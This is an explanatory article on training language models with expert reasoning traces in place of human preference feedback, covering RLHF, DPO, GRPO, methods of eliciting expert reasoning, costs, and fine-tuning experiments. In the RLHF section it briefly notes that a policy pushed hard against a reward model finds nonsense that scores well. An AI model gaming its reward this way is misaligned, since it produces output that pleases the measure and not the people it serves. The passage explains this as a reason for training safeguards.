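# Using expert reasoning traces in place of human preference feedback when training language models

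## What does it mean to train on expert reasoning instead of human preferences?

A language model picks up most of its knowledge by predicting text. Developers then train it further to behave as they want, which requires a criterion for which outputs to make more likely. For chatbots, the best-known criterion is preference feedback, in which people compare two or more outputs and say which is better. Some researchers now train instead on expert reasoning traces, which record the steps by which a skilled person, or a model standing in for one, reaches a judgement or an answer.

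Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, writes to a clinic to ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A language model drafts two replies. Draft A advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. Draft B, which is longer and friendlier, says a few days of ibuprofen with food should be fine. A doctor reads both and picks A. Preference feedback records only that A is a better reply to this message than B.

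The doctor could instead write out the thinking behind the choice:

> Warfarin already slows clotting. Ibuprofen makes platelets less effective and irritates the stomach lining, so taking the two together makes a serious bleed more likely, even with food. Paracetamol is safer, but heavy use over many days can strengthen warfarin's effect, so I need to know how much and for how long. I also need to know why the knee is sore, because on warfarin, a swollen knee after a knock may be bleeding into the joint. I should ask about that first.

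The trace includes the reason for rejecting B and a question missing from both drafts. A model trained on the one-line record needs many other comparisons to learn whether doctors dislike B for its advice, length or tone.

### Pretraining and the RLHF pipeline

In pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but it may not answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

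The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that project. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The trained model then produced several answers to each prompt in a larger set of 33,000, and the contractors ranked them. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it. This last stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model evaluated the answers in place of the contractors.

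A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Nobody tells it what the number should be. The developers fit it to the comparisons through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training lowers $-\log P$ for the choice the person made. If the doctor picked draft A and the reward model scores it two points below B, the loss is 2.13. When A leads by two points, the loss is 0.13, which leaves little to correct.

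Only the difference between scores matters, so raters never have to agree on an absolute scale, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. This helps because the same person may rate the same answer differently on different days. The formula assumes that people's choices reflect a single hidden quantity, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls the "latent true reward". Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce this to "better" or "worse" before they train the reward model. An answer marked "better" may still be wrong. If both drafts to the warfarin patient had been dangerous, the doctor could still have picked the less dangerous one, and the reward model would have learned from that choice too.

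In the final stage the language model takes the role that reinforcement learning calls the policy, meaning a source of outputs that something else can score. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy generates. The second is a penalty based on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used the proximal policy optimisation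 (PPO) algorithm, which also limits how much a single update can change the probability of what the policy generated.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences. It assigns a score to any string of tokens, and Hanada notes that only a tiny fraction of possible strings mean something to a human reader. A policy optimized hard enough against the reward model will find nonsense that scores well.

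With these precautions, the method worked well enough to become standard. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the best policy under the objective above determines the reward, up to a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore replace the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which uses the policy's own probabilities, and train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

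### Imitation, and whose text the model learns from

The first stage of the InstructGPT recipe, training on answers that people wrote, goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Its loss for a text $y$ of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything in the text before token $t$. At each position the model sees the prompt and the true text so far, and pays according to how little probability it gave to the token that really came next. A token to which it gave a probability of one half costs 0.69; one to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6. This is the pretraining loss again, on text that somebody chose for its quality, and developers normally leave the prompt itself out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

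The loss measures how closely the model matches one particular text. It doesn't evaluate other answers, including equally good ones and bad ones the model might have written. A preference comparison covers whole responses and includes an example of what to avoid. Lambert considers this an advantage of RLHF, which he says also generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning.

Another difference is whether training is on-policy or off-policy, which matters for nearly every experiment on reasoning traces. Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own outputs, and off-policy when it learns from text produced elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's words is off-policy. The model learns to predict each token from text the expert wrote, but in use it must continue from its own text. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Learning Reasoning Rewards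 from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once the model strays from the paths the demonstrations cover, nothing in its training has taught it to compare possible next steps or recover from a mistake. For example, if a model trained on the doctor's traces starts by calling warfarin a painkiller, no trace shows it how to continue, because no competent doctor would have written that.

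RLHF with a reward model is on-policy, though in large training runs the sampling often lags slightly behind the latest update. DPO is off-policy by default because it trains on a fixed collection of pairs. In the preference literature, people also use "on-policy" more loosely for comparisons between answers that came from the current model or a close relative of it.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

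For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge it. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program can extract its final number and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests that the model's program must pass. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward, and training on it uses the same loop as RLHF but without the reward model. The policy writes several answers, the checker scores them, an update makes the correct ones more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent reasoning models trained this way. They write a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that precedes an answer, but the checker usually scores only the answer.

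The update needs a standard for doing well on each problem, since a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence of skill. For this, PPO uses the expected reward, which a second network estimates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less computation. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

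If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every answer's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Many developers therefore discard problems that are too easy or too hard for the starting model. Lambert reports that a common rule is to keep those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A model that never produces a correct solution gets no help from this method, which is one reason to train it on someone else's reasoning first.

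GRPO can use rewards from any source, including a checker or a reward model fitted to preferences or to expert traces. When an experiment reports GRPO as a baseline, it helps to know which reward it used.

### How a trace can serve as the criterion

The simplest way to use a trace is to train the model to imitate it. Developers run supervised fine-tuning with the patient's message as the prompt and the doctor's reasoning and final reply as the target text. This is only a small change from RLHF, which already begins by imitating people. The InstructGPT contractors demonstrated answers, and a trace adds the thinking that comes before the answer. The model is then judged by how closely it matches the expert's own words.

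A trace can also be evidence about what the expert values. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of expert behaviour and infers a reward under which that behaviour looks good. The policy then trains on its own outputs, using the inferred reward. Fanconi and colleagues apply this to reasoning by training a second model to tell good traces from bad ones, converting its outputs into rewards, and training the policy with GRPO. The policy can reason in its own words, and the reward is meant to rise when its reasoning shares the qualities that made the expert's reasoning good. However, the second model might learn to recognise the experts' style rather than good reasoning.

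The remaining possibility is to use the expert's trace as a reference for grading the model's own reasoning. A grader could compare the model's attempt with the doctor's notes and check whether it identifies the clotting risk and includes a question about the swelling. Fanconi and colleagues use a weak form of this, counting the model's traces as good examples if they reach the same final answer as the expert's and as bad examples if they don't. They acknowledge that the test is crude. A trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a mostly sound trace with a mistake at the end counts as a bad example.

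Imitation requires a record worth copying word for word, including its length and the writer's habits. Rough notes might be enough for a grader if they include the steps that matter.

### Who writes the traces

This literature uses the word "expert" broadly. Fanconi and colleagues say their demonstrations may come from humans or from powerful language models, and their experiments use three datasets. People wrote the solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems that take little expertise to solve. For MedReason, a set of clinical questions, language models wrote the reasoning and medical doctors checked its quality. For MMLU-Pro, which covers many scientific subjects, language models alone wrote the reasoning.

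Results from one kind of trace may not hold for another. When a stronger model writes the traces, the smaller model learns from the stronger one, which is usually called distillation. Distillation can be very useful, and Lambert holds that for ordinary instruction data, models now write better answers than most human writers can supply at scale. But it is poor evidence that a model can learn a doctor's or an editor's judgement from a written record. Traces written by a model and checked by a doctor fall somewhere between distillation and traces the doctor writes. The doctor can remove a false claim about warfarin, but a reviewer who only approves or rejects traces will not add the question about the swollen knee if the model left it out.

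Traces from human experts are much scarcer than those generated by models. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, trained a model on about 100 expert traces from recorded conversations in which a questioner drew out steps the expert would otherwise have skipped. OpenThoughts, a public dataset of reasoning traces distilled from a single model, has 1.2 million examples.

### Why people want an alternative to preferences

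Zou and Xu argue that a preference pair can show which response an annotator preferred but conveys little of the reasoning behind the choice, and that crowdsourced annotators are seldom experts in the field they are judging. It also matters whose preferences the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

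Raters also tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that agree with them, and these unintended preferences can pass through the reward model into the trained model. If the patient had been choosing, the friendly draft B might well have won. The problem gets worse as models improve. According to Hanada, raters who know less than the model may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow or reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

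Human preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. The comparisons work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so the data can become less useful as models change. Text written for imitation doesn't need to come from such a model, but it has the off-policy weakness described above.

Verifiable rewards remove the need for raters, but only where a program can check the result. There is no answer key for the reply to the warfarin patient, a legal opinion or a short story. Fanconi and colleagues begin their case for traces by noting that in many practical settings a reward is hard to define, while demonstrations are comparatively easy to get.

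Preference feedback caught on because both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. A doctor can choose between two drafts in the time it takes to read them. Writing a reasoning trace takes longer, even for a doctor who knows exactly why one draft is wrong.

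## How is an expert's reasoning recorded?

The doctor wrote the note about the warfarin patient after making the decision, for someone else to read, so it may not match how they reasoned at the time. Perhaps the doctor saw the words "warfarin" and "knee", suspected a bleed at once, and only then checked what the drafts said about painkillers. Perhaps they briefly considered another drug and rejected it. Neither is in the note, and an hour later the doctor may not remember.

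### What experts leave out

Experts can't put some of what they know into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it, and an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to name a sign of it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in 1966 he summarized the problem as "We know more than we can tell" (quoted in Zou and Xu, 2026, *BC Protocol*).

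Other steps were once explicit but have become automatic. A novice works through a task deliberately, one step at a time, and remembers enough of the steps to report them. With practice, the steps merge. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) cites studies by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in which experts had less access than novices to their own thought processes on familiar tasks.

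The term "expert blind spot" comes from research on teaching. Nathan and colleagues describe a study in which 105 teachers ranked algebra and arithmetic problems by how hard their students would find them. Students who had finished a year of algebra solved under 30% of the problems presented as equations and over 50% of those presented in words. High-school teachers expected the equations to be easiest, and their ranking was unrelated to how students did. Middle-school teachers, who had less mathematical education, predicted the order well. Nathan and Petrosino found a similar pattern among 48 trainee teachers in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003).

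Those studies measured how well people who know a subject can judge what learners find difficult. Zou and Xu use the idea to explain why experts skip steps when they write down their reasoning. This extension is reasonable, and the work on automatic steps supports it, but the teacher studies didn't test it.

Experts also leave steps out on purpose. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, point out that people write mathematical solutions to teach other people, so they leave out steps the reader can fill in. One geometry solution in their data assumes without proof that an angle is acute. Published solutions rarely include failed attempts or corrected mistakes.

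A good recording method might recover steps that the expert skipped out of habit or to save the reader effort, but it is much less clear that any method can recover reasoning the expert could never put into words.

### Writing, thinking aloud and interviews

The easiest method is to ask the expert to write down their reasoning. This captures the conclusion and the reasons the expert would defend in front of colleagues. It loses most of the hesitation, because experienced writers clean up their prose as they go. The written argument may also follow a different order from the expert's thinking. In the solo-written traces that Zou and Xu collected, the expert nearly always stated a thesis and then gave the evidence for it, strongest first. People are unlikely to reach a judgement in that order, though it is a sensible way to present one.

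Ericsson and Simon's alternative was to have people think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds while they do the task. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* that this helps because people who speak during the task have no chance to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. A doctor who thought aloud over the two drafts would probably mention the drug they considered and dropped. They still wouldn't mention a step that had become automatic, because it wouldn't pass through their mind.

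Thinking aloud also produces fragments of speech that make poor training text. Borchers and colleagues worked with 630 utterances from ten students solving chemistry problems, some as short as "Two atoms". Someone has to fill in what such a remark refers to, and using a language model for this is risky. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue the students' thinking in a novice's voice, it followed "Two atoms" with a worked solution to the whole problem. Its continuations were longer than the students' own remarks and followed much more smoothly from what came before. Experts' speech is more orderly than students', so the distortion might be smaller for them, but Borchers and colleagues didn't test that.

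In some jobs, experts can't stop to explain their reasoning as they work. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, an interviewer takes the expert back through a high-pressure decision afterward. The interviewer can ask what the expert noticed and which options they rejected, both of which experts often leave out of written accounts. But the method relies on memory, and by the time of the interview the expert knows how things turned out. They may sincerely offer reasons that fit the outcome better than what they were thinking at the time.

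Knowledge engineers used these methods in the 1980s and 1990s to build expert systems, programs that applied IF–THEN rules taken from specialists. Much of what specialists said in interviews was hard to turn into rules. Language models can train on ordinary prose, so they don't need this conversion. For this reason, Zou and Xu present their work as a revival of knowledge engineering.

### Working backwards from finished work

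Experts have already published a great deal of reasoning, which researchers can reuse instead of asking them for more. Mendes and colleagues collected 417 problems from a long-running American mathematics competition, with solutions that volunteers had posted on a wiki. They also collected 669 olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, the US team's coach, with his permission. Court judgments and referee reports are possible sources outside mathematics. In all of these texts, the writers included what they thought readers needed and left out the kinds of material described above.

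To fill the gaps, Mendes and colleagues gave the problem and the human solution to a copy of the model they planned to train, and had it write out a detailed solution as if it were working alone. This restored many missing steps but also introduced false ones. Because the model had access to the next result in the human solution, it sometimes wrote a faulty derivation that ended at that result, which the researchers call a rationalization shortcut. These shortcuts are arguably worse than gaps, because a careful reader can at least see a gap. The difference matters in training, where different versions of the same solutions gave very different results.

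A short story doesn't come with even a partial derivation. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start from the finished text and search for a plan that could have led to it. Given a request $x$ and a finished text $y$, they look for the reasoning $z$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,z)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t}\big)\Big)$$

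This quantity, the perplexity, is the exponential of the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. It measures how hard the text is for a model to predict. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token of the story a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one in ten. A plan that includes the twist makes the ending easier to predict, so it lowers the perplexity.

The search begins with a rough plan written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. The same model then works through the plan one segment at a time, proposing more detailed versions of each segment with the finished text in view. The search keeps the version that gives the lowest perplexity, and ends when the perplexity falls below a target or after a set number of rounds. The prompt includes an instruction not to copy from the finished text, but the scoring favors plans that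 reveal details of the story, because those plans predict the story well.

The team built 20,000 traces like this from stories on a Reddit writing forum, out-of-copyright books and public collections of chatbot answers. For the books, they also had GPT-4o invent a request that the opening paragraphs might have answered. They prompted for phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can..." to make the reasoning sound more human, but discarded traces where these phrases still appeared in the last tenth of the text, because such traces might teach a model to reason in loops.

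Such a trace may be good training material even though nothing in it is evidence of how the author worked. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the traces, mixed with public reasoning data in mathematics, code and science, and had other models grade its writing. Without the 20,000 examples, its score on a test of story continuation and similar writing fell from 87.5 to 73.7. But leaving them out removed the stories as well as the reasoning, so we can't tell which of them helped. A better comparison kept the stories but replaced the refined plans with the rough first ones. The score then fell only to 84.5, though on academic and engineering writing it fell from 72.2 to 66.7. The search does seem to improve the training text, whether or not it brings the plan closer to what the author was thinking.

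### The BC Protocol

Zou and Xu propose having two people talk the reasoning out. A domain expert explains a judgement, and a questioner listens for the places where a conclusion arrives too quickly. The letters B and C stand for the questioner and the expert, and come from the authors' first names, Bo and Chao. The procedure has five steps:

1. The two agree on what to discuss. The questioner needs some familiarity with the field but doesn't prepare a list of questions.
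2. They talk, out loud, about one decision the expert has made. When the expert skips from a premise to a conclusion, the questioner asks how they got there.
3. Once the expert finishes a stretch of reasoning, the questioner may change something the expert has silently assumed and ask what would follow.
4. The questioner decides when to stop.
5. Someone transcribes the recording, including its hesitations, and divides it into separate judgements. They discard the incomplete ones, take out small talk and minor questions, and turn the rest into continuous text.

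Suppose the doctor says the clinic should ask about the patient's knee before recommending anything. The questioner could ask what the doctor would do if the knee had ached every winter for ten years. The doctor might reply that a bleed would then be much less likely, and that they had been assuming the pain was new. The advice depends on that assumption, which appears in neither the patient's message nor the doctor's note. Zou and Xu call this counterfactual probing and consider it the most powerful kind of question in the protocol.

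In Zou and Xu's method, the questioner decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the answer felt obvious, which is where the hidden steps are. If the questioner stops too late, an expert who has run out of real reasons will start inventing some. Zou and Xu acknowledge that the quality of a trace therefore depends heavily on when one person chooses to stop.

The protocol relies more on choosing the right people than on rules for the conversation. The expert and the questioner must both care more about finding the real reasons than about looking clever. The questioner should know enough to follow the expert but not so much that the two share the same assumptions, a condition called "calibrated ignorance". The protocol includes no standard test for finding such a person, so another team could follow all five steps and still not know whether it had applied the protocol properly.

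Zou and Xu say an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 training samples, but their own experiment produced 20 samples in about three hours, or roughly seven an hour.

### Twenty conversations against twenty essays

The experiment concerned judgements about fiction, mainly detective and mystery stories. Zou and Xu produced 20 traces by conversation, and the same expert wrote 20 more alone on the same topics. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored every trace from 1 to 5 on five dimensions without being told how it was made, giving 600 ratings. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods produced equally good traces.

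| Dimension | Conversation | Solo writing | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | below 0.001 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | below 0.001 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Use of counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

Conversational traces scored far higher on naturalness than written ones, with no overlap between the two groups. But the scoring guide defined naturalness as the presence of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. Writers remove these features, while transcript editors are told to keep them under the protocol. The result therefore confirms that edited speech still sounds like speech, as most people would have expected.

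The protocol is meant to recover the steps that experts skip, but the results on this are disappointing. The conversations were no better than solo writing at making unstated premises explicit, and any gain in completeness was too small to distinguish from chance. The traces averaged only 1.50 out of 5 for using counterfactuals, even though these were the questioner's most valued move.

Zou and Xu offer several explanations. The judges may have given credit for a premise whenever the expert used a technical term that implied it. The expert may also be unusually explicit when writing alone, and neither participant had trained in the harder kinds of questioning. They estimate that about 50 samples would be needed for the differences in completeness and counterfactuals to reach significance, but the experiment found no advantage on unstated premises that a larger sample could confirm. The experiment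 can't show whether these explanations are right.

There are also reasons to distrust the scores. The two participants were the paper's two authors, so the expert who wrote the solo traces had helped invent the method they were being compared with. The judges were all language models, and they agreed poorly with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.38 for unstated premises and around zero or below for everything else. Zou and Xu attribute the low figure for naturalness to a lack of variation within each group. That explanation works only if they calculated alpha separately for each group, because judges who rated one group near 5 and the other near 1 should have an alpha close to 1 across all 40 traces.

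A trace that sounds natural isn't necessarily useful for training, either. Zou and Xu argue that dense, polished text teaches a model to pile up terminology, while live reasoning teaches it to think like the expert. They trained no model in this experiment, but in *Creative Quality Alignment* they fine-tuned one on traces from the protocol. Other evidence is mixed. *LLMREI* (2025) reports that a chatbot fine-tuned on recordings of people interviewing clients about software did worse than models with no such training. Its developers suspected that it had picked up the rambling style of speech, though many of the interviews were also of low quality. Wang and colleagues found that hesitation helped with literary writing, where scores fell from 70.6 to 62.0 when they stopped prompting for phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait". Scores for academic and engineering writing barely changed. A model had generated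 all of that hesitation, so the benefit can't have come from preserving an expert's real doubts.

### What traces cost

Mendes and colleagues say that expert solutions to hard mathematics problems could cost more than $1,000 each. The article they cite, Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, doesn't support that figure. It reports a $7,500 reward for each problem that a mathematician devised and OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, but gives no price for writing out the reasoning behind an answer.

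Hourly rates are a better guide, although they cover AI training work in general. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Typical offers are lower and vary widely between platforms. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 to $300 an hour.

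In the BC Protocol experiment, each trace took about nine minutes, including editing. If the questioner earns as much as the expert, their combined pay at those median rates is between $7 and $90 per trace, or $120 at the rate for civil rights attorneys. Pay for a hundred traces would then be at most $12,000. This is a rough estimate from one pair discussing fiction, and a difficult diagnosis or a long proof could take hours. The estimate also leaves out the platform's fee and any checking by a second expert.

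AI companies already spend far more than this on specialists. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that one recruitment firm's annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that leading developers probably spend more on human data than on computing power for training. However, Hornstein and Weinberg describe the lawyers, doctors and PhD holders as grading models' answers, which they can do without writing down their reasoning. A developer who wanted conversational traces would also have to find good questioners, and Zou and Xu regard finding and pairing the right people as the main bottleneck.

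## What happens when a model imitates expert reasoning directly?

Researchers have tested supervised fine-tuning on expert traces mainly in mathematics, where answers are easy to mark, and the results have been poor. In several experiments, models learned more from another model's text than from a skilled person's, sometimes even when the other model's answer was wrong.

### Fifty problems, written four ways

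*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. The researchers, many of them at NVIDIA, asked former math competitors, by then students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics and write down their thinking in great detail. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model that doesn't normally produce long chains of thought, on the 50 solutions.

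The test consisted of 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, each with a single numerical answer. The model tried every problem 64 times. Pass@1 is the average share of correct answers, and the majority score counts a problem as solved if the most common of the 64 answers is right.

After training on the first version of the solutions, the model had a pass@1 of 5.5%. These solutions were already long, at about 2,700 tokens each, so the team revised their form three times. In the second version, headings marked the phases of the work, including "But wait..." where an approach failed. The third added a section on simple special cases, of the kind a teacher might suggest. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because the volunteers had tended to solve a problem first and then state each conclusion before its reasons.

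| Who wrote the training traces | Number | Pass@1 | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| People, second version | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| People, third version | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a chat model following instructions | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Fourth version, edited by a chat model that also saw examples | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
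| Chat model alone (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning model (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| Reasoning model (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The revisions didn't help, and the later versions did slightly worse than the first. But training the same student on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, raised its score above the 11.7% achieved by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model specialised in mathematics.

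Du and colleagues suspect that the human traces, written by several people, varied too much in style for a model to find what they had in common from only 50 examples. Scores rose when a single chat model edited the traces, which fits this explanation, but the editing also changed other things. It cut the average solution in one of the two edited sets from nearly 3,200 tokens to under 1,400, and it must have made both sets read more like the work of a Qwen model, which is what the student was. A set of 50 solutions by one person would have tested the explanation better, but the team didn't collect one.

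It is also unclear whether training on the human traces made the model worse, because the comparison doesn't include a score for Qwen2.5-32B without fine-tuning or example traces in its prompt. With 20 of the QwQ traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on the volunteers' traces. Based on these figures, the model may simply have learned very little from the human traces.

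The QwQ traces, on the other hand, worked almost regardless of how the team chose them. Training on fifty traces that ended in a wrong answer gave 21.2%, as did training on five solutions to each of ten problems. Sorting the problems by difficulty made little difference. But the student model had to be large enough, since models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained nothing from the same traces.

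### Learning from wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, looked at wrong answers more systematically. They used training problems from GSM8K (the grade-school arithmetic collection described earlier), MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks). They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a chat model from Google, attempt each problem 64 times, and kept one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer where they could find both. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the right-answer traces, the wrong-answer traces, or the human solutions that came with the datasets.

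| Student and test | Human traces | Model traces, wrong answer | Model traces, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% |

A wrong final answer doesn't make the whole trace wrong. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor problems in six of them. They also read ten right-answer traces and found four fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain rules. It counted some combinations twice but still reached the correct total of nine by luck.

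The GSM8K result, where training on wrong-answer traces beat training on right-answer ones, calls for some caution. A wrong-answer trace can only come from a problem the larger model sometimes fails, so those 594 problems were probably harder than the random sample used for the right-answer traces, and training on harder problems may help more. The researchers also report the best test score each model reached at any point in training, which somewhat inflates the scores in every condition.

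Correctness still matters. Chandra and colleagues had the same Gemma model write traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with the right-answer ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 18% on MATH when a quarter of the traces were flawed, about the same as with human traces. When all of them were flawed, it scored 8%, below the untrained model's 12%. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires reaching a target number by exact arithmetic, the same student scored 36% after training on right-answer traces and 16% after training on wrong-answer traces.

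Training on thousands of human solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 12% to 17%, but the untrained model also reached 17% when its prompt contained four worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, rising from 13% to 19% with either method.

### Traces that people struggle to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether models, like students, learn best from clear reasoning traces. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 3,800 questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They used four kinds of traces, none written by a person: DeepSeek R1's own reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of that reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's explanations, and short correct derivations that a program built from the relevant facts.

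Training on R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate student for three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. The program's derivations produced some of the least accurate students. The researchers then showed the traces to 100 people recruited online, 25 for each kind of trace, and asked how easy they were to follow. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, the lowest of all, while the program's scored between roughly 4.6 and 4.9. Readers rated the mental effort of following R1's traces at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the program's.

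The experiment undermines the assumption that a trace will train a model well because people find it easy to follow, a quality experts work hard to achieve when they write for readers. It doesn't show that clarity itself does harm, because the summaries had to stay under 100 words, so the traces differ in length as well as clarity.

### Skipped steps and missing dead ends

One explanation for the failure of human traces is that experts leave out steps. A model trained on these traces learns to skip the same steps, whether or not it could have justified them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that finds such gaps in written solutions and fills in the missing reasoning. Other models learned significantly more from the repaired solutions than from the originals.

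In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, however, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut the middle out of long model-written traces before training on them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 75.2% over three benchmarks when trained on the cut traces, compared with 73.5% when trained on the complete ones. This seems to suggest that missing steps may not matter much.

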